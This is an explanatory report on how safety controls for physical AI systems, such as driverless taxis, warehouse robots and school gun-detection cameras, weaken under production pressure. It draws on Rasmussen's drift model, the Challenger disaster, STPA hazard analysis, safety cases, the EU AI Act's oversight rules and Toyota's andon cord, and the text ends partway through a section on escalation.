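# Governance controls for AI systems that act in the physical world, and how to design them to hold under pressure

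## What these systems and controls are, and how pressure weakens controls

A physical AI system is software that moves a machine, or that directs people's physical work or a physical response, with little or no human action in between. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind. The organisations that build and run these systems rely on controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. A control can be a piece of engineering, a procedure or a legal duty. Most organisations have controls on paper, but many of these controls weaken under production pressure, which arises when people must meet deadlines and output targets and limit costs while also keeping the system safe.

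### Three systems

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. The service operated in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state data published in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) relays a report from the news site Semafor that Waymo means to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by that date. Safety staff have to work alongside targets like this one, though a growth plan is not evidence of carelessness.

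*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes warehouses where mobile robots take over internal transport while people continue to pick, pack and check. The occupation remains, but its tasks change. Where software also assigns the tasks, it sets the pace of the human work, and that pace can harm workers even if no robot touches them.

The camera system is a less obvious example of AI acting in the physical world. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland use Omnilert, software that searches images from 9,500 school cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged a student at Kenwood High School who had been eating crisps. The Banner reported that police told him to get on the ground at gunpoint, handcuffed and searched him, and found the crisp bag. Liu's term "embodied AI" covers only machines with bodies, so it excludes this system even though its mistake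 led to physical force.

AI systems that act in the physical world differ from software that only produces text mostly in how little time people have to respond to an error. A reader can discard a bad paragraph, but a pedestrian has only a second or two to react, and nobody can undo an injury. Ono argues in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* that developers in physical settings cannot simply patch a failure afterwards. That is a little too strong, since a robot that drops a carton does no lasting damage. Developers can also correct the software of a whole fleet after one crash, although this helps only other pedestrians, not the one already hit.

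### Four basic controls, and who owns them

Ownership depends on the distinction between the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Waymo is both, while in Baltimore County, Omnilert is the developer and the school district is the deployer. Liu points out that when the two are separate, the developer can change the system, but the harm happens on the deployer's premises.

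Assessment before release starts with hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a robot's sensors missing a kneeling worker. The developer's engineers may write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also propose operating limits, which are the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which the system is approved. The system passes a release gate only if it meets criteria the organisation set in advance, and an executive normally signs the approval. The deployer is responsible for a further assessment of its own site, because the developer has not seen it.

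The operations staff who run the system day to day are responsible for monitoring it. They watch for injuries and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A driverless taxi firm also uses remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle advice or information.

An escalation path is the route by which a warning reaches someone with the authority and the time to act on it. The person who notices something wrong starts the escalation, and managers are responsible for the rest of the process. Some organisations shorten the route by giving a named person stop authority, the recognised right to halt the system without prior approval. Ono wants executives to set out which decisions no algorithm may make, designers to turn those limits into stop rules and monitoring, and frontline workers to have the right to intervene without penalty.

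In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks whether controls exist and operate. An internal audit department, a regulator or a public inspector may be responsible for it. Auditors increasingly check against legal requirements. According to Liu, the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies generally from 20 January 2027, and the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

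The Kenwood incident shows how easily existing controls can fail. Omnilert's alert went out to fifteen people at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, trained safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the school's principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and officers arrived at 7:23. According to the Banner's account of the state inspector general's findings, anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the text message that cancelled the alert. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it misses, may also have played a part. The human review worked in about two minutes, but its result did not reach the one person who was about to act. District officials told the inspectors that administrators had received training before the system went live, but the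 inspectors could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs.

### Drift towards the boundary

The Kenwood muddle happened on one evening, but controls also decay over years in organisations where nobody intends it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) models how this happens. Its author, Jens Rasmussen, had spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

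Rasmussen's model starts from the fact that every job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. No instruction settles every detail, and people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by working to rule. Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing the work as a space with three edges: beyond one the company goes broke, beyond another the workload is more than people will bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

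Two forces act inside the space. Managers push practice away from the economic edge, towards lower cost, and workers push it away from overload, towards less effort. Because conditions vary from day to day, people are always trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Staff keep the variations that turn out to be cheaper or easier. Together, the two forces move practice towards the edge of safe operation. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while somebody keeps it up.

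A company can see from its accounts that it is losing money, and tired staff know that they are tired, but there is no such signal for the safety edge. Defence in depth, though good engineering, makes this worse. Designers of hazardous systems build in several protections, any one of which should be enough, so when one lapses, nothing happens because the others still hold. Take a warehouse where workers radio the control room before they step into the robot area, and the robots also carry scanners that stop them near a person. Workers find the radio call tedious and drop it, and nobody gets hurt because the scanners still work. Months later a technician who knows nothing about the radios makes the scanners less sensitive to cut down on false stops. Either change alone would have been tolerable. Rasmussen's own example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, where people in different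 departments had each economised on something (loading, docking, schedules) and none could see how it all combined. He argues that if one particular error had not set off such an accident, another would have done so later.

He therefore concludes that wider safety margins tend to disappear, because people adapt and use them up. He thinks it more promising to find the boundary, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise there.

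Rasmussen built the model from field studies and the records of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. It establishes the direction in which pressure pulls an organisation, but he did not measure a rate of drift, so it cannot show how fast a given warehouse is drifting. Disasters are also a biased sample, since firms that felt the same pressure and stayed safe produce no court reports. Sociologists still argue over whether accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems (normal accident theory) or whether some "high reliability organisations" avoid them through constant attention to small failures.

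### When the standard drifts too

In Rasmussen's model, practice shifts while the boundary stays fixed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a worse problem in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The official idea of what was acceptable had shifted too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, with the second ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the rings' history flight by flight. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected gas to touch the rings. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a ring burned 0.053 inches deep, and nobody reported it at the next top-level readiness review. In December 1982 managers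 at NASA's Marshall centre conceded that the backup ring might not hold. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA officials signed a waiver, which is a recorded permission to operate despite a missing control or an unmet criterion. The next shuttle flew about a week after the last signature.

More burns followed in February 1984. Thiokol now calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA kept flying on that margin of about five per cent. In June 1985, an inspection found a nozzle-joint ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle and then waived it for every flight that followed. Mulloy agreed when a member of the Commission suggested that the criteria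 for flight had gone up as experience of erosion went up.

In each round, engineers found damage, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. Reviewers judged the damage against what the previous review had accepted, so each flight that survived a known fault widened the range of faults they considered normal. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why this seemed reasonable to the people involved. Signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none. Some were weak, because the circumstances looked like a fluke. In time, the signals became routine. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so they ended up approving the wider range of faults even though the review process was formal and adversarial.

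Cold made the rings stiff, and the joint was at 31°F on the morning of the launch. The evening before, managers had looked at the temperatures of only the flights with ring damage and seen no pattern. According to the Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Vaughan concludes in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that this was a mistake, not misconduct. The evidence supports her conclusion for many of the managers. In its chapter on the launch decision, the Commission found that those who made it did not know the recent history of the rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Her conclusion fits some of the engineers badly, because they had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol had warned in writing of "loss of human life", and a colleague opened a report that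 October with the word "HELP!" These engineers had no way to reach anyone who could stop the flights, and nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

NASA reorganised afterwards, but Vaughan sees the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. This time the problem was foam, which had struck the shuttle on earlier flights. One reason Vaughan gives is that NASA's safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

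### Why a stop is hard to defend

Simple arithmetic helps explain why sensible people keep a faulty system running. Suppose a warehouse supervisor notices that the robots brake late at one crossing. Closing the crossing for the shift would cost $2,000 in late orders. Leaving it open carries a 1 in 500 chance of a serious injury, which would cost the company $1 million, not counting the harm to the worker. The expected loss from leaving it open is $1 million divided by 500, or $2,000, so the two choices are equal on money alone, and giving any weight to the worker's harm makes closing the crossing the better choice.

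The records give a different picture. If the supervisor stops, that day's figures show the $2,000 cost but can't show whether the stop prevented an injury, because 499 times out of 500 there would have been none anyway. If the supervisor keeps running, the shift will probably go well, and the supervisor will become slightly more confident that late braking is harmless. A supervisor who ignores the fault for 100 shifts still has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of a spotless record. A perfectly safe crossing would also produce a spotless record, so 100 clean shifts are only weak evidence of safety, as were the space shuttle's 24 successful launches before the Challenger accident.

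### Five views of what makes a control hold

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to make controls hold. Some want the developer to prove the system safe before release, while it is still easy to say no. Others trust a person on the spot with the authority to stop the system, who can respond to problems that no assessment foresaw. Engineers who doubt both assessments and human attention prefer limits built into the machine, which hold whatever the shift target is. Others expect every system to meet situations that nobody tested, so they rely on close monitoring in use and fast correction. Still others think a company under pressure will not police itself, so controls hold only with outside checks, penalties and worker representation.

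They disagree on four questions of fact: whether safety assessments hold up under a launch deadline, whether people catch a machine's errors when time is short, whether organisations act on warnings when doing so would reduce output, and whether audits and penalties change what organisations do or only what they write down.

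## The case for proving safety before release

Roger Boisjoly told the commission on the Challenger accident that, the night before the launch, he and his colleagues had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. They didn't have enough data to prove it, and the shuttle flew. Safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, argue that whoever wants to deploy a system must show that it is acceptably safe, and should delay deployment if the evidence is thin. Evidence about new systems is usually thin, so the decision to deploy often depends on who has the burden of proof.

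They also argue that saying no is easier before launch, when it takes some engineering time and perhaps a redesign, than a year later, when the company has leased depots, hired staff and told the public that its cars are safe. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in *STPA Handbook* that analysts who start at the concept stage can shape the design, while flaws found late mean expensive rework. Liu cites a more general version, the Collingridge dilemma, that people can shape a technology most easily before they know its consequences. The dilemma is also awkward for the case for proof before release, because saying no is easiest when there is the least evidence for it. Engineers who want such proof therefore need a way to find dangers by analyzing the design.

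### Hazard analysis without broken parts

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) out of dissatisfaction with older techniques, in which engineers break a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the numbers. Those techniques work for valves and relays, but software doesn't wear out, and it can cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. The landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected but had left out of the software requirements. No part broke, but the software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

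According to the handbook, every comparison has shown that STPA finds all the accident scenarios that older methods find and many more, at lower cost. That claim deserves some skepticism, because Leveson invented the method and the handbook supports the claim by citing presentations at STPA workshops. Finding more scenarios also does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

### Four steps and a hidden bus signal

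In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi comes up behind a van waiting behind a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The law requires traffic to wait while the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign. The van hides the arm and all but one of the lights from the taxi. The taxi can wait or overtake both vehicles.

The analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. Here these include the death or injury of a child. The analysts then list the hazards, which must be states of the whole system, such as "the taxi passes a school bus while children are getting on or off". On most days no child would step out at that moment, but analysts using STPA assume the worst-case surroundings. "The camera misses the light" is not a hazard because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from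 it will overlook others. The analysts turn the hazard into a design rule that the taxi must not pass a school bus at such times. They add a second rule in case the first fails, which is that a taxi that has begun to pass must detect the mistake and stop short of the children's path.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Managers, who set the operating limits and approve the software, are at the top. Below them are the remote assistance staff, then the driving software, then the brakes and steering. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a process model, which is its current picture of the world. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. In this one, the remote assistant receives only images from the taxi's cameras, so when the software sends a request for advice, the assistant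 will be looking at the back of the same van. The school district knows where its buses stop, but the diagram has no line from the district to the taxi company.

In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be dangerous, shown here for the brake command.

| How a command can be unsafe | The brake command in the bus case |
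|---|---|
| The controller fails to give it | The software does not brake while children are getting off |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The software brakes hard beside the bus and leaves the taxi standing in the children's path |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The software brakes only after the taxi has drawn level with the bus |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes while the last child is still crossing |

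Each entry describes what is actually happening on the street. The analysts consider mistaken perceptions of the street in the fourth step, when they look for causes. The camera may capture the one visible light between flashes, so the software classes the bus as parked. Or the camera may catch the edge of the stop arm, but the software has learned what a stop sign means on a pole and not on a bus. The remote assistant, seeing a van and no lights, may advise the taxi to go round. The analysts also look at correct commands that don't have the intended effect, for instance when the software brakes in time but wet leaves lengthen the stop.

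They write requirements from these scenarios. The most useful one requires the taxi to treat every stopped school bus as unloading until it can clearly see that all the lights are off. Taxis will then sometimes wait behind empty buses, and passengers will complain. This requirement is easier to add before launch, when it is one line in a specification, than after launch, when a manager has to defend a change that slows trips near every school.

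The fourth step relies heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. The handbook describes the four kinds of unsafe command as provably complete, but that proof covers only the categories, not the causes analysts think of under each one.

In a real case similar to the invented one, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into Waymo taxis that had driven past school buses during pick-up and drop-off, mainly in Austin, Texas. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo seems to have tried two fixes that failed, and that a recall in December 2025 did not fully solve the problem. Koopman roughly estimates that the taxis break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.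 Nobody had been hurt when Koopman wrote, and the board had not yet published findings. If the fault had been there all along, Waymo had either missed it or left it unfixed. If it was new, the taxis had driven their earlier millions of safe miles on different software, so those miles did not predict how they would behave around school buses.

A reader of Koopman's article objected that driverless cars may save many lives overall even if they handle a few rare situations worse than people do. This is a serious argument against a heavy burden of proof, since human drivers keep killing people while the developer collects evidence. But there are usually options between running the whole fleet and running none of it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours only, which would have kept most of the benefit, and Waymo refused.

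### Claims, arguments and evidence

STPA produces a list of dangers and requirements, and the safety case is the developer's argument that it has dealt with them. The developer makes a claim about the system, offers evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, down to claims that a test can settle.

For the taxi, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on certain streets at up to 25 mph. One of the smaller claims is that the taxi does not pass an unloading school bus. The argument for this is that the software holds the taxi back whenever it recognises a school bus and cannot confirm that all the bus's lights are off. The claim is therefore true only if the software recognises a half-hidden bus early enough for the taxi to stop short of it.

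At 25 mph the taxi travels 11.2 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to react, the taxi covers 5.6 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 15.7 metres (11.2² divided by 8), so the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop. Suppose that in track tests with a van blocking the view, the software sometimes doesn't recognise the bus until the taxi is 18 metres away. The claim fails, and anyone reading the safety case can see why. The developer can improve the recognition or lower the approved speed near schools to 15 mph, at which the taxi needs only 9 metres to stop.

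Kelly (2011), in teaching material on safety cases, explains that setting all this out helps because developers know more about their products than regulators do, the evidence is scattered, and the judgements that connect it often go unstated. A safety case states those judgements so that others can dispute them, but it still falls short of proof. Tests with one van make the claim more probable, but they can't show that the software handles every van.

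UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, describes what such a safety case must contain. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. It must cover the driving software, but also maintenance, data networks, pedestrians, emergency crews, and what happens when the vehicle goes outside its operating limits. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken after release to check that the vehicle behaves safely and that the assumptions in the safety case are true. Under the standard, the developer chooses the technology and sets the pass marks.

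Under the standard, a developer shows conformance through a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the independent assessor may be one of the developer's own employees, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Even an honest employee may feel pressure to meet the launch date. Defence, aerospace and railway companies have long used safety cases, yet researchers have little empirical evidence of how much they improve safety, and formal safety assessments did not prevent the loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 or the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

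### Impact assessments ask who bears the errors

Some physical AI systems don't move machinery. For example, an ambulance service might want software to rank emergency calls, which would make low-ranked callers wait longer. In a safety case, the developer would show how often the software ranks a heart attack too low and argue that this is rare enough. In an impact assessment, the ambulance service would ask which callers the software misjudges. If it does worst with people who have strong accents, a low average error rate can hide a serious danger to that group. The service would also ask how a dispatcher can override a ranking and how a family can contest one afterwards.

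Contesting a decision helps when it can still be reversed, as with a refused loan. But if an ambulance service's system mishandles a call about a cardiac arrest, the harm happens within minutes, and a complaint can only help later callers. The service therefore needs the safety case as well as a complaints process.

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out an assessment of this kind, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they may suffer and how people will oversee the system. It must also set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must do this before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. However,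 Article 27 doesn't set a threshold for passing the assessment or require the deployer to wait for the authority's consent.

The duty also applies to fewer organisations than its name suggests. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes an exception for safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic. A public ambulance service would have to assess software that ranks calls, but a private warehouse would not have to assess software that sets the pace of picking.

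### What the law requires before release

The developer's central duty under the AI Act is risk management. The European Commission's online text of *Article 9* describes a process that continues throughout a high-risk system's life. The developer identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It removes what it can through design, controls the rest, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has already defined.

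This amounts to a legal release gate. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because a team that wrote down 21 metres in March will find it harder to accept 18 in June. But the developer picks the threshold, and Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges.

None of this binds developers yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026 is as follows, with the British and UN rules for comparison.

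| Rule | Main requirement before release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses such as employment, education and emergency dispatch | Risk management and testing, plus a rights assessment by some deployers | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Risk management and testing | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment by the manufacturer | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
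| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorisation of the vehicle | Law since May 2024; the government's timetable puts full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | Type approval | In force since January 2021 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems in general | Safety case and audit of the manufacturer's safety management | Draft scheduled for a vote in June 2026; could not bind before about January 2027 |

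The AI Act's rule about proving safety before release also gives developers a reason to release early. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Under the amendment's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A developer whose system is nearly ready in the autumn of 2027 will therefore have a legal reason to release it before December.

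The amendment removed machinery, including robots, from the AI Act's full high-risk regime and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. That is fair from August 2028, the deadline for the AI requirements, but the Machinery Regulation starts to apply about eighteen months earlier, on 20 January 2027 (older guides give 14 January, a date since corrected, as IBF Solutions notes). Between those dates, manufacturers must still assess a robot's risks, and an outside body must examine safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

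Much also depends on how a developer classifies its software. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software which only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a safety component, as long as its failure creates no safety risk. A company that sells routing software for warehouse robots would naturally call it optimisation, but the software does not meet that condition if a routing error can send a robot into an aisle where people are working.

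EU vehicle rules were already outside the AI Act's full regime, so Article 9 does not directly bind the developer of a driverless taxi. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act comes closer to what Leveson and Koopman want. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and the safety principles behind that decision must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also requires a named organisation to be responsible for how the vehicle drives. Most of this depends on detailed regulations under the Act, so the government planned to start with pilot services.

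The UN rules matter because many countries approve vehicles under a shared 1958 agreement. Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways. Under the broader draft, a manufacturer would have to present a safety case for its driving system as an international condition of approval. Countries have six months after notification to object to a new regulation, so even a vote in favour in June would not have made the draft binding by now.

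### Streets that nobody can list

Article 9 covers only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, and sceptics object that this leaves out most of what happens on a street. Unlike a factory cell, which contains a robot, a fence and a few trained workers, a street contains vans, snow, carnival floats and children who suddenly turn back. No team can list every combination, and road testing cannot fill the gaps because the worst combinations are too rare. Sceptics conclude that a safety case for an open street would omit most of the situations it needs to cover.

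STPA analysts list hazards, which are far fewer than the situations a system might face. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards for the whole system. The rule that a taxi must wait until it can see that all the bus's lights are off applies whether the view is blocked by a van, an overhanging branch or snow on the lamps, even if nobody thought of snow. But rules like this slow the taxi down, and a taxi that waited for certainty about everything would never move, so the developer has to make some assumptions about the world.

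The developer writes those assumptions down in the safety case so that people can monitor them after release. Suppose a taxi's developer assumes that every school bus in the city is large and yellow, and in September the school district hires some white minibuses. If the assumption is in the safety case, someone at the company is responsible for checking it with the district each term, and the company sends the taxi back to the release gate before it meets a white minibus. If nobody wrote the assumption down, the company may learn about the minibuses from a video of its taxi driving past a line of children. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are meant for monitoring assumptions like this one.

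The reply works only if someone can see when an assumption fails. Koopman notes that most reports of Waymo's violations came from Austin because school buses there carry enforcement cameras, while reports in Atlanta depended on bystanders. A developer can write down the assumption that its taxis stop for school buses and still have no instrument that shows when they don't. No one can monitor an assumption that the developer didn't notice making. When such an assumption fails, nothing in the safety case will reveal it, and someone or something on the street has to catch the error as it happens.

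## The case for a person who can stop the system

The main reason to put a person in a position to stop or correct the system is that people can draw on everything they know about the world when a situation falls outside what the designers tested. Suppose the engineers behind a driverless taxi assumed that all school buses are yellow. A crossing guard who sees children with rucksacks climbing out of a white minibus would still know it was a school bus, without having been trained to recognise one.

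Companies that run driverless vehicles accept a version of this argument. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff supply human context when a driverless truck meets something like an unusual road closure. Interiano was answering questions that US Senator Edward Markey had sent to seven companies. Motional, another of the seven, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes and avoiding things. People dealt with many of these obstacles until the software improved. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

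Supporters of human oversight also argue that somebody must answer for each decision. An ambulance dispatcher knows that putting the wrong caller first could mean having to explain the choice or even losing the job, but software faces no such consequences. The argument fails, however, if the company appoints someone to take the blame but gives them no chance to prevent the harm. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* warns that a nominal supervisor offers little protection when intervening is practically impossible.

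The last argument is that anyone affected by an automated decision deserves a person who can change it. The student whom police handcuffed at Kenwood High School could not contest the software's alert before the officers drew their guns. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives gig workers a right to human review for much the same reason. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats European guidance that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by having someone routinely apply the results without influencing them.

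These arguments have won support from people who otherwise agree on little. The EU's legislators wrote human oversight into the AI Act. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he is working on legislation to restrict how companies use remote staff. The Teamsters, a union that represents American truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023. The union was also defending jobs, though that doesn't make its safety argument wrong. For decades, Toyota has let assembly workers interrupt production.

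### Four ways to involve a person

The strictest form of oversight is to have a person approve each action before it happens. May Mobility's remote staff approve or suggest driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Prior approval works only where the system can safely wait for it. It also tends to weaken with repetition, because someone who has approved 300 sensible proposals will probably look less closely at the next one.

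Under supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, like a worker beside a robot's emergency stop or a safety driver behind the wheel. The supervisor can catch a mistake the machine has missed, but must stay alert through long hours when nothing goes wrong. In a fatal 2018 Uber crash, the safety driver had been looking away from the road.

Waymo relies mainly on a third arrangement, in which the software requests help from remote staff who don't watch the cars. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation, keeps driving in the meantime, and usually resolves the ambiguity before anyone answers. One person can therefore serve many vehicles, but the software won't request help when it misreads a situation with high confidence.

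Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there, but it is much less able to check the answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

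Finally, people can review events afterwards. May Mobility records its remote staff's screens and opens a ticket to review their actions later, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. A review comes too late to prevent an injury, but it can reverse a wrongful suspension from work and reveal a pattern that nobody noticed in single cases.

### What EU law asks of the overseer

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The developer builds some of them into the system, and the deployer carries out the others.

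The article lists what the overseer must be able to do. An ambulance dispatcher whose software ranks emergency calls, for example, must understand the software's limits, such as poor results with strong accents, and remain aware of automation bias. The dispatcher must be able to spot odd rankings and interpret scores correctly. The dispatcher must also be free to ignore or reverse a ranking, and able to halt the software "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. A button that made waiting callers vanish from the screen would not meet that condition.

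Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, but this does not give them the power to stop it.

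Article 14 leaves out some things that an overseer needs: a minimum time for a decision, a limit on how many machines one person may oversee, and protection for an overseer who stops the system and turns out to be wrong. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises a fuller list from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection watchdog, under which operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

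Article 14 will cover the dispatch software from December 2027. Like Article 9, it will not apply directly to robots or driverless vehicles, even though their need for a stop button is more obvious. For vehicles, Article 109 requires only that future technical rules take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". Machinery law, however, has long had its own rules on emergency stops.

### The cord above the assembly line

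Toyota's andon cord is probably the best-known example of stop authority. "Andon" is a Japanese word for a lamp. If a worker fitting a car seat finds that a bolt won't tighten, the worker pulls a cord that runs along the line. A board lights up with the workstation's number, and the team leader comes to help.

The line keeps moving for roughly 5 to 30 seconds after the worker pulls the cord, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. If the leader and the worker fix the bolt within that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise it stops at the next fixed position, where each worker has finished one complete job.

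An immediate halt would interrupt other workers mid-task, and the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* explains that this could cause new mistakes, such as incorrect assembly. Even a halt at the fixed position does not have to stop the whole factory. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, the line is split into segments with a small stock of cars between them, so the next segment can keep working for about ten minutes at most. Toyota UK describes the entire line pausing at its Burnaston plant, so the layout may differ between factories.

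All this depends on a team leader who is free to respond. *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (Lean Blog, 2026) describes the leader's job as being available when someone needs help and, between calls, investigating what caused earlier ones. Keeping someone free on purpose can look like waste to an accountant. According to Lean Blog, Ford installed cords in a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, and created team leaders to answer them. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would be compared with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and that the role might be cut if it didn't prove its value.

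In 2007 the BBC reported that Ford workers in Dearborn pulled the cord twice a week, while those at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it about 2,000 times. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Comparing two plants gives weak evidence, and one of these was brand new, but it seems unlikely that Ford had a thousand times fewer problems. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that a worker who pulls the cord lights a numbered lamp that everyone can see, while one who lets the fault pass still goes home at the same time. The supervisor's reaction to a false alarm therefore strongly affects whether workers pull the cord again.

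The comparison with physical AI is imperfect, because a 30-second delay is acceptable for a loose bolt but not for a robot arm swinging towards someone's head. A robot area therefore needs an emergency stop that works at once, as well as something like the cord for a worker who thinks the robots have started braking late. Toyota also never relied on human attention alone. Its machines detect many faults and stop themselves, so that, as Toyota explains, nobody has to stand and watch them.

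### Four steps against the clock

When the person who notices a problem can't solve it alone, the warning has to travel along an escalation path. Whether it arrives in time depends on a simple test:

detection time + notice time + decision time + action time < time until harm

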